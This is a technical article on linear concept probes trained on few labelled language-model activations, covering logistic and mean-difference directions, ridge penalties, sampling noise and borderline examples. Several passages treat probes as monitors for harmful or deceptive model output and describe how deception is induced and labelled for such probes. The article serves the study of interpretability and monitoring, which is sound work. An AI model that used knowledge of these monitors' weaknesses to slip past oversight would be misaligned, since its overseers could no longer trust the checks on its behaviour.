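# Concept probes trained on few labelled activations: how they generalise and what their directions represent

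## What a concept probe is and what it is meant to show

A concept probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for whether some concept is present. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position; papers also call it a hidden state or an internal representation. Computational linguists built early probes to find out what networks encode about grammar. Developers now also use probes to monitor models, for instance to flag harmful replies or deception, because a linear score takes almost no extra computation once the model has produced the activation.

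Probes are often trained on only dozens or hundreds of labelled examples, while an activation has thousands of dimensions. Many different probes therefore fit the same examples equally well, but they can make different predictions on new text and use different directions in activation space to represent the concept.

### From a sentence to a score

Truth is a convenient example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with different cities and countries, so geography determines whether each sentence is labelled true or false. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but replacing France with Australia makes it false.

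A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Its layers then revise these vectors in turn, adding information from earlier tokens to each one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, one for each token at each layer, and anyone training a probe has to choose which to use.

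A probe's accuracy depends on the layer it is trained on. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for ambition, envy and two other abstract concepts at every depth of Llama-3-8B. Before the first layer, the probes did about as well as chance, because the last token's vector did not yet contain any information from the rest of the text. At every later layer, they scored well above chance. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probes for whether a statement is true are most accurate in the middle layers.

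Researchers usually take the activation at the last token, because only its vector can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark checked this choice by patching. They saved LLaMA-2-13B's activations on a prompt ending with a true statement about Toronto, then copied them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with Toronto changed to Chicago, which made the statement false. One group of swaps that moved the model's answer towards TRUE was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, so they took the activation at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, activations sometimes clustered by the word itself (such as "China"), whether or not the statement was true. Such differences, which are unrelated to the concept, are called nuisance variation.

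In longer texts, the concept may appear anywhere, so a probe has to combine many tokens into one score. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried averaging all the token vectors equally as an alternative to using only the last one. An attention probe uses a weighted average, in which a second trained vector q gives token t a weight proportional to exp(q·hₜ). A similar probe scores each token linearly and then averages the scores using weights of the same exponential form.

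Whatever the pooling, the linear probe itself is simple. It has one weight per dimension, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Its score for an activation h is

w·h + b,

that is, each entry of h times its weight, all added up, plus the offset. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. Activations with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to w, and a training example whose activation lies near that surface is a borderline sample.

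Logistic regression, the most common way to train such a probe, looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

Here N is the number of examples, yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b). *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this exact form on the last token of each sentence. A statement with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88, which adds 0.13 to the sum if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The last term is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights to keep the probe from fitting its training set too closely; λ sets its strength. The resulting w is the logistic direction.

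A cruder recipe needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

This is the mean-difference direction, also called mass-mean, difference-of-means or CAA. In *How Context Shapes Truth* it classifies reasonably well, though logistic regression does better.

### Testing the score

A linear probe with fewer training examples than dimensions can usually fit any labels, even random ones. A good score on the training examples is therefore uninformative, so researchers test the probe on examples held out from training. Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a dataset and test on the rest; Abdelwahab and colleagues train on 70%, keep 10% for tuning and test on 20%. The test examples must also be properly separate from the training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct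 Answers* (2026) probes many activations from each chain of reasoning. Because these activations resemble one another, it splits the data by question, so that no chain appears in both training and testing.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. AUROC does not depend on how common each class is. In the chain-of-thought study, only 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B are positive on average, so a classifier that labels every activation negative would be right 83% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. However, AUROC ignores the threshold, so a probe can rank new text perfectly and still flag all of it when used as a monitor with a fixed threshold.

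Held-back examples from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, so they share its incidental patterns. If the true sentences all happened to be longer, a probe that detected only length would pass the test. To avoid this problem, Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote their positive and negative examples in pairs with a common sentence pattern. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or recipe, where the incidental patterns may not hold. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect in-distribution. On the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 because they classified the true sentences as false and the false ones as true.

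Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as how closely two terms are associated, as Paris and France are, could do this. Close association goes with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. Text probability follows a similar pattern. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for the plain city statements and at −0.63 for the negated ones.

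### Three claims behind a good score

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) set out the usual reasoning in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. When a linear probe separates examples of a concept from other examples, they take this as evidence that the network has learned the concept, and they take the weight vector w of an effective probe to point in the concept's direction. Readers often add that the network relies on this direction when it produces its output. The probe's accuracy is then used to support three claims that need different evidence: that the concept can be read from the activations, that w is the concept direction (the direction along which the model itself represents the concept, if there is one), and that the model uses that direction.

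Probes of individual layers go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image network without changing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. Whether information is readable from a layer therefore depends on the kind of probe used.

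A held-out score supports this claim only when compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio found that even the random layers of an untrained network cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a score comes from the probe itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two tasks, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, even though the probes had nearly identical scores on the real task.

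Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) teaches it, but it has two limitations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on a randomly initialised model and reported a substantial drop in accuracy, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The method also relies on words that recur. Truth and deception are properties of whole sentences, and Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that it is unclear how to apply the method to such properties.

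As a substitute, Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training set and tested the probe on the real ones. A probe trained that way should fall to chance almost by construction, so we learn little from the drop. They also compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and it still classified well. This check is more informative because such a small probe has much less room to memorise.

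**Finding the concept direction.** In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a linear classifier's weights to represent a concept. For a concept such as stripes, they collected example pictures, in some experiments only 30, and trained the classifier to distinguish their activations from those of random pictures. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary the "concept activation vector". Because even an arbitrary set of pictures yields such a vector, they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if the results were consistent.

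Consistency rules out flukes, but a probe can still consistently find the wrong direction, even if it classifies perfectly. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0), with strength t = 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and an unrelated feature along (1, 1), with a strength f that varies from sentence to sentence. The activation is then (t + f, f). A probe with w = (1, −1) computes t + f − f = t, so it never errs, although w is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. A probe along the truth direction computes t + f, so it errs whenever f has the opposite sign to t and a magnitude greater than 1. The difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences is (2, 0), which is the right direction, if there are enough examples for f to average out. Marks and Tegmark describe the general case and conclude that the best direction for classifying can differ from the direction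 of the concept.

There must also be a direction for the probe to find. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts, at least approximately, as directions or subspaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The distinction matters when comparing directions. If a stretched copy of an activation space counts as the same space, the angle between w and the concept direction has no fixed value, because stretching changes angles.

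Showing that w is the concept direction therefore requires evidence other than the score. The direction should change little when the training set is resampled, and it should still classify correctly on data where association and truth differ, such as the negated sentences. The clearest test is to compare w with a direction that the experimenter knew in advance.

Belinkov's review says a main limitation of probing is that a probe's success does not establish that the model uses the property being probed. The probe is trained after the network has learned its task, and its success only shows that the activations correlate with the property. The review describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.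 *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the same distinction in the work of the philosopher Harding, who holds that activations represent something only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information to do its task.

To test whether a model uses the direction w, we have to intervene by changing the activation along w and seeing whether the output changes. Kim and colleagues used infinitesimal changes. They computed how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes as the activation moves towards "striped", and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises. Larger interventions add a direction while the model runs (steering) or remove it (erasure). Neither is guaranteed to have much effect, even when the probe classifies well. Marks and Tegmark's probes classified about equally well, but some of the probes' directions changed the model's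 answers far more than others.

### Why labels are scarce

The concepts that developers most want to monitor are harder to label than statements about cities, and Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, observes that labelled conversations are scarce for these concepts. The standard approach is to have another language model write the training examples.

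Examples of deception are hard to find. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Telling FIBS* that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so the researchers induced lies with deception games, instructions, pressure and disreputable personas. But induced lies are hard to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, but more likely it has a trained reflex. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions in a fiction. Some prompts also appear to change what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer could be honest. In each case the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues suspect that for current models there may be no fact of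 the matter about what those are.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling a different concept, "knowing falsehoods". They train mostly on cases where the transcript alone is enough to decide the label, such as a reply that contradicts a tool result a few lines earlier. This gave them 163,016 labelled transcripts, far more than most probes get. However, the label leaves out intent and does not cover statements that are true but misleading.

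## How far a small sample fixes the probe's direction

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out exactly how many different labellings of a sample a linear classifier can fit. There are 2ᴺ ways to sort N points into two classes, and Cover counted the ones that a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce without error. If the points lie in d dimensions and are in general position, which means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent, the count is

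C(N, d) = 2 Σₖ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d−1.

Cover and Efron trace the result to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a boundary that reproduces an old labelling can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly one way or the other puts the point in either class, so that labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension fewer to turn in, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

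For three points in a plane, the formula gives 6 of the 8 labellings, and for four points 8 of 16. In general, a boundary can reproduce half of all labellings when N = 2d, and Cover proposed this value of N as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. When N is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C(N, d) = 2ᴺ. A probe trained on 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings perfectly, including random ones. Random labels would become hard to fit only at around 8,000 examples.

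*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives a formula for a probe whose score on every training example exactly equals that example's label, whatever the labels are. The probe's weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of the matrix X are the training activations and the vector y holds their labels, as +1 or −1.

Cover also asked whether the training labels determine the class of a new point. The point is ambiguous if one error-free boundary classifies it as positive and another as negative. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. If the labels are random, almost every new point remains ambiguous up to about 2d examples, and half are still ambiguous at 3d, or 12,288 examples here. Cover noted that this calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: examples of one class tend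 to cluster, and training procedures tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap.

Real activations are usually separable too. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six labelled datasets at 28 layers each and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The count is approximate because some of the fits did not fully converge. Activations are not always in general position, however. Before the first layer of a model like Llama, all sentences that end in a full stop have the same last-token vector, so no boundary can separate those with different labels.

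The error-free probes can differ enormously in direction. Two hundred activations span at most 200 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,896 dimensions at right angles to all of them. Adding any vector from those dimensions to w changes no training score. If the added vector is long enough, the new direction has a cosine near 0 with the old one. (The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.)

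### How training chooses a direction

In practice, a trained probe's direction w is a weighted sum of the training activations. Each step of gradient descent on the logistic loss adds such a sum to w, so a probe that starts at zero stays in the space the activations span. A ridge penalty has the same effect, because a component outside that space would lengthen w without changing any training example's score. Training recipes therefore differ only in how they weight the examples.

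For logistic regression, setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives those weights:

w = (1/(2λN)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ.

Each activation hᵢ contributes to the probe's direction in proportion to yᵢ − pᵢ, the gap between its label and its predicted probability. The penalty λ controls how unequal these gaps are.

When λ is very large and the classes are balanced, the weights in w are tiny, so every score is close to zero and every probability is close to ½. The gap is about ½ for each positive example and about −½ for each negative one. All examples therefore count about equally, and w points along the mean-difference direction. It also points this way when the classes are unbalanced if the probe has an unpenalised offset b, because the offset absorbs the imbalance.

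When λ is small, the scores are large. A positive example with a score of 2 has a gap of 0.12, while one with a score of 10 has a gap of 0.000045, so the first counts about 2,600 times as much. If a stronger penalty shrank those scores to 0.02 and 0.10, the gaps would be nearly equal, at 0.495 and 0.475. Weakening the ridge penalty therefore shifts the probe's direction from an average over all examples to one determined by the few borderline examples nearest the boundary.

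Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens at the end of the dial where there is no penalty at all. If a probe already separates the data, multiplying w by 2 always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and w grows forever. As it grows, the examples with the smallest scores increasingly dominate the gradient. After t steps,

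w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the max-margin direction, the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training points. Since log t keeps growing and ρ(t) does not, the probe's direction converges to it.

The loss falls like 1/t in the number of training steps t, but the distance between the probe's direction and the max-margin direction falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million just halves it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening w while slowly rotating it. A probe trained for a few thousand steps may therefore still be far from the max-margin direction, even if its training loss is almost zero.

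The theorem also has conditions that many probes do not meet. It covers plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size, leads to a different direction. They also omit the offset, b. Adding it the usual way, as an extra input that always equals 1, gives a boundary that minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². A ridge penalty that shrinks towards zero also gives the max-margin direction, but a fixed penalty generally does not, so researchers who use a standard solver with its default penalty get a direction somewhere between the two ends.

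There is some reason to prefer a large margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that only some of the directions that fit the training data generalise, and that classical bounds guarantee better generalisation for larger margins. But those bounds concern errors on new data from the same source and do not limit the angle between w and the concept direction.

Support vector machines, another family of linear classifiers, also have a setting that moves their direction between the mean-difference and max-margin directions. This constant, C, determines how heavily errors count, so a small C corresponds to a large ridge penalty. Carmichael and Marron's *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) proves that with balanced classes, every C below a threshold that depends on the diameter of the data gives exactly the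 mean-difference direction. If the classes are separable, every C above a second threshold, which depends on the gap between the classes, gives exactly the max-margin direction. Logistic regression only approaches these directions as its ridge penalty becomes very large or very small.

They also show that accuracy can be a misleading guide for choosing C. In one example, they drew 20 points per class in a plane and then added one more point to the positive class. With a small C, the direction stayed close to the mean difference, but the offset moved so far that the classifier put every point in the larger class. Its accuracy was therefore close to chance even though its direction was good. The same problem can occur during cross-validation on a balanced dataset, because the folds may be slightly unbalanced.

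### The sampling noise in a mean difference

The mean difference is the easiest direction to analyse, because its error comes entirely from averaging too few examples. Suppose the true class means are a distance Δ apart and each activation equals its class mean plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. With n examples per class, each entry of a class average has variance σ²/n, and each entry of the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n. The expected squared length of the error is the sum of these variances over all d dimensions, which is 2σ²d/n.

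In high dimensions, almost all of this error lies at right angles to the true direction, which is only one dimension out of d. The estimate is therefore the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are Δ and √(2σ²d/n), and its cosine with the true direction is

cosine ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 2σ²d/n).

With d = 4,096, σ = 1 and Δ = 8, 64 examples per class give an error with a squared length of 128, twice that of the signal, and a cosine of 0.58 with the true direction. Raising n to 512 cuts the squared length of the error to 16 and raises the cosine to 0.89. The table also shows the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples, which is the square of one probe's cosine with the true direction, and the accuracy on new examples with the threshold midway between the classes. Both follow from the same model.

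| Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | Angle | Cosine between two separate probes | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 76° | 0.06 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.58 | 55° | 0.33 | 99% |
| 512 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.80 | 99.98% |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 10° | 0.97 | 99.996% |

With 64 examples per class, the probe classifies 99% of new examples correctly, although its direction is 55 degrees off. The classes are eight standard deviations apart, so even a badly tilted direction separates them. As the sample grows, held-out accuracy levels off long before the direction settles. This matters to anyone who plans to add the direction to a model's activations or remove it from them.

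If the classes have different sizes, the squared error becomes σ²d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), so the size of the smaller class limits how high the cosine can go. When positive examples are scarce, adding negatives that are easy to collect is therefore a poor substitute for adding positives. With 50 examples of each, the cosine in this example is 0.53, and even an unlimited supply of negatives would raise it only to 0.66.

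Real activations do not have equal variance in every dimension. Gao and colleagues, for example, rescale each coordinate before training so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of penalty. When the variance is uneven, the total variance replaces σ²d in the formula. Suppose that 100 dimensions have a variance of 1 and the other 3,996 have a variance of 0.01. The total is then about 140, and 64 examples per class give a cosine of 0.97. Applying the variance of the noisiest dimensions to all 4,096 would give a total of 4,096 and a cosine of 0.58, which is far too pessimistic.

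When variance is uneven, however, the remaining error falls mostly in the few noisy dimensions, where it need not be at right angles to the true direction and can vary a lot from sample to sample. Those dimensions may also carry other features of the text, and if these correlate with the labels, more examples do not remove their effect on the probe.

The strength of the ridge penalty also matters more when the variance is uneven. If the noise is equal in all dimensions and the dimensions far outnumber the examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular and have nearly the same length. All examples are then about equally far from the boundary and get similar weights, so very weak and very strong penalties give almost the same direction. Carmichael and Marron describe a related effect called data piling, in which, with enough dimensions, there are directions along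 which all training examples of a class have exactly the same score. When most of the variance lies in a few dimensions, some examples are much nearer the boundary than others, and different training methods can produce clearly different directions.

### How much directions vary in practice

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured sampling noise for the method of Kim and colleagues, which separates pictures of a concept from random pictures. They held the concept examples fixed, drew between 10 and 300 random examples, trained 50 probes at each size and summed the variance of the weights across all dimensions. They repeated this for images, tables, text, and combined text and images. The text models were a BERT-based sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a small language model. In every setting, the variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is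 the number of random examples, as expected from the mean-difference formula.

Wenkmann and Garreau also proved that, for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. As N grows, √N times the difference between the estimated weights and their limit tends to a normal distribution. The choice of layer, penalty and optimiser mainly changed the size of the variance and did not change the 1/N trend. The mean difference was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time, partly because it needs no optimisation, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it when the goal is a stable direction.

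Their limit still differs from the concept direction. Every run uses the same concept examples, so the measured variance leaves out the error from having only a few of them. Broden, a common source of concept pictures, has about 50 examples per concept on average. Adding more random pictures does not remove that error, as in the calculation above with 50 positives and unlimited negatives.

A measure computed from a stable direction can still vary between runs. Kim and colleagues measure the share of a class's pictures whose score rises along the concept direction. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to pictures whose score barely responds to the concept, so that a tiny change in the direction switches the score from rising to falling. They recommend averaging this measure over several runs with modest samples instead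 of doing one large run.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, treat the spread between probes as information about the concept. Their method, Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), represents a concept by a distribution of directions. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". For each concept, they trained 1,000 logistic probes, each on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions drawn with replacement. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 1,000 weight vectors, treating the dimensions as independent, and sampled new directions within one standard deviation of the mean.

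In Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, the trained directions for "bird" had pairwise cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9, and the cosines generally rose with depth. The probes shared only a small part of their training data. If the labels were random, mean-difference directions from subsets with so little overlap would have an expected cosine of only about 0.17. The probes are therefore picking up a common signal.

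The sampled directions agreed even more closely, with cosines above 0.93 with each other and roughly 0.88 to 0.93 with the trained directions. Most of that agreement follows from the sampling rule. If the rule excludes values more than one standard deviation from the mean in each dimension, only 29% of the variance remains. With an average cosine of 0.85 between trained directions, that reduction alone would give cosines of about 0.95 between sampled directions and 0.90 between sampled and trained ones.

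Zhao and colleagues motivate GCS with the idea that a concept may have several facets and occupy a subspace with more than one dimension. But a single fixed direction would also produce a spread of estimates, because each probe is trained on a limited sample. Training on larger subsets could distinguish the two explanations. Sampling noise should shrink as 1/N, as it did for Wenkmann and Garreau, whereas a real subspace would leave some spread behind. Until someone shows that some spread remains, it is safer to read the distribution as describing uncertainty in the probe's direction.

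The centre of the distribution is still useful, because averaging many probes cancels much of their individual noise. The sampled directions classified about as well as the trained ones, and sometimes better. However, one probe trained on all the data used to build the distribution steered Llama-2-7B towards joyful film reviews about as well, with a best joyfulness rating of 3.02 against 2.98 for the average of the sampled directions. Training one probe on the pooled labels may therefore achieve most of what the 1,000 probes achieve.

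### Tuning the penalty

Gao and colleagues' method, RAPTOR, instead uses a single logistic probe and tunes its ridge penalty separately for each model, layer and concept. It first rescales each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set. It then tries 100 penalties, from 10,000 times stronger to 100 times weaker than a common default, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Finally, it retrains the probe on the combined training and validation data and converts the weights back to the original coordinates.

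The search runs from the strongest penalty to the weakest and changes its choice only when accuracy improves, so a tie goes to the stronger penalty. On easy data, where many penalties do equally well, this favours strong penalties, which produce a direction that averages over all examples. Because of the rescaling, that direction in the original coordinates is the mean difference with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance, which reduces the influence of noisy coordinates.

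Gao and colleagues explain the role of the penalty with an idealised model. The activations are random normal vectors with p dimensions, and a hidden "teacher" direction determines the probability of each label. Both p and the number of examples n grow without limit while the ratio n/p stays fixed. Standard theory, which assumes a fixed number of dimensions, can be inaccurate here, but the fitted weights still split predictably into a part of length a along the teacher direction and a part of length r at right angles to it. Three equations determine a and r from n/p, the penalty and the signal strength.

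The probe's cosine with the teacher direction is then a/√(a² + r²), and two probes with independent errors have a cosine of about a²/(a² + r²) with each other. For a given signal strength, test accuracy depends only on a/r and rises with it, as the cosine with the teacher direction does. So in this model the penalty that gives the best accuracy also gives the best direction, which would justify RAPTOR's way of choosing the penalty. This conclusion depends on the activations having equal variance in all dimensions and no correlation between them. With correlated features, a probe tilted away from the concept direction can classify better than one that points along it, as in the earlier example where the best classifier was 45 degrees from the truth direction.

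The model also implies that, with the dimension fixed, accuracy should follow the ratio n/p as the sample grows. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The median correlation between measured accuracy and a predictor based on the theory was 0.90. This is modest support, because each correlation rests on six sample sizes and they reported results for the penalty that gave the best rank correlation in each case.

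Their main benchmark covers 36 pairs of models and datasets. The six models come from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and have 3 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets cover film-review sentiment, statements about cities, common claims, factual statements, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. The benchmark compares RAPTOR with a logistic probe that uses a fixed default penalty, the mean difference, GCS and xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method.

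The stability test covered three of the models and all six datasets. Each of 20 runs dropped a random 20% of the examples and retrained the probe. The stability score is the average cosine between the probe directions from different runs, ignoring sign and averaged over layers. The table gives the median score over the 18 model-dataset pairs.

| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Median stability |
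|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |

Tuning the penalty improves accuracy over the fixed default, and it improves stability in 15 of the 18 pairs. The accuracy gain is largest where the classes overlap. For hate speech in Qwen2.5-32B, tuning raises accuracy at the best layer from 68.3% to 75.9%, whereas for statements about cities both versions reach about 99%. On the common claims, even the mean difference beats the fixed-penalty probe in all six models, apparently because the default penalty is too weak to keep the probe from fitting noise that averaging removes.

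RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is less robust. On the factual statements, it led by 1.9 percentage points at the best layer when the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets. When Gao and colleagues put each subject in only one of the two sets, the lead fell to 0.01 points. RAPTOR still beat GCS by almost 3 points on that test.

The stability scores are inflated because the runs share data. Two runs that each keep 80% of the examples have, on average, 80% of their data in common. For a mean-difference direction, this overlap alone gives an expected cosine of about 0.80, even if the labels are random. In the earlier example with 64 examples per class, this test would give a stability of 0.86, although the cosine with the true direction is only 0.58. The mean difference's score of 0.99 is high enough to be informative, since it corresponds to a cosine of about 0.98 with the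 direction that unlimited data from the same source would give. This conversion does not apply to logistic probes, but overlap affects them too, so RAPTOR's 0.90 does not mean that its direction has a cosine of 0.90 with the one it would reach with unlimited data.

The mean difference is the most stable method in the table and also the least accurate. Stability measures how tightly a method's estimates cluster around the direction it would reach with unlimited data. That direction can differ between methods and also depends on the dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that directions for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. Collecting more examples from either dataset would make its direction more stable but would not bring the two directions closer together.

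## How samples near the decision boundary turn the direction

The gap between an example's label and its predicted probability, which sets the example's weight in the logistic direction, depends only on its margin m. The margin is the score w·h + b, with the sign flipped for negative examples. It is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly, and it grows with distance from the boundary. The example's pull on the weights is

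1 − σ(m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ).

An example on the boundary has a pull of 0.5. The pull drops to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. One example on the boundary therefore has about the same pull as 75 examples at a margin of 5. The pull rises towards 1 as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary.

If the offset b has no penalty, training stops when the pulls of the positive examples and those of the negative examples have the same total. The logistic direction is then a weighted average of the positive activations minus a weighted average of the negative ones, with the pulls as weights. The mean-difference direction uses equal weights, and in the max-margin limit only the examples nearest the boundary have weight. Carmichael and Marron show that the direction of a support vector machine also always runs from a weighted average of one class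 to a weighted average of the other.

### Two examples out of 102

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with the concept on the x-axis and nuisance variation on the y-axis. Fifty positive examples lie at (3, 0) and fifty negative ones at (−3, 0). Any reasonable method finds the concept axis, (1, 0). Now add one borderline positive at (0.5, 1) and one borderline negative at (−0.5, −1).

The max-margin direction comes from the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. By symmetry the offset is zero, so the borderline pair requires 0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and the other hundred examples require 3w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that meets the first condition is (0.4, 0.8). It also meets the second, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The max-margin direction is (1, 2), which is 63 degrees off the concept axis. The hundred ordinary examples don't affect it, and adding fifty thousand more at the same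 two places wouldn't change it.

The mean difference barely changes direction. The positive examples now average (150.5/51, 1/51) and the negative examples average (−150.5/51, −1/51), so the difference points along (150.5, 1), only 0.4 degrees off the axis.

Both probes classify all 102 training examples correctly, but only the mean-difference probe correctly classifies a new positive at (1, −1). It gives the new example a positive score, while the max-margin probe gives it a score proportional to 1 − 2 = −1.

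A logistic probe with a ridge penalty falls between the two. The table shows its solution for this dataset at several penalties. The default is C = 1 in common software, or λ = 1/(2N) in the notation used here.

| Ridge penalty | Angle from concept axis | New positive at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely strong | 0.4° | correct |
| 100 times the default | 1° | correct |
| Default | 14° | correct |
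| 1/100 of the default | 40° | correct |
| 1/10,000 of the default | 50° | wrong |
| Shrinking to zero | 63° | wrong |

At the default penalty, each borderline example has a pull of 0.21 and each ordinary one a pull of 0.005. The two borderline examples make up 2% of the data but account for 45% of the total pull. The probe's direction is still only 14 degrees off, and the penalty has to be about 570 times weaker before the probe misclassifies the new example. The max-margin calculation is therefore a worst case for probes trained with standard settings.

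However, the same setting can be strong for one layer and weak for another, because its effect depends on the size of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by 10, the probe can reach the same scores with weights a tenth as large, which makes the penalty term 100 times smaller. In this example, that change alone would turn the default probe from 14 degrees to 40.

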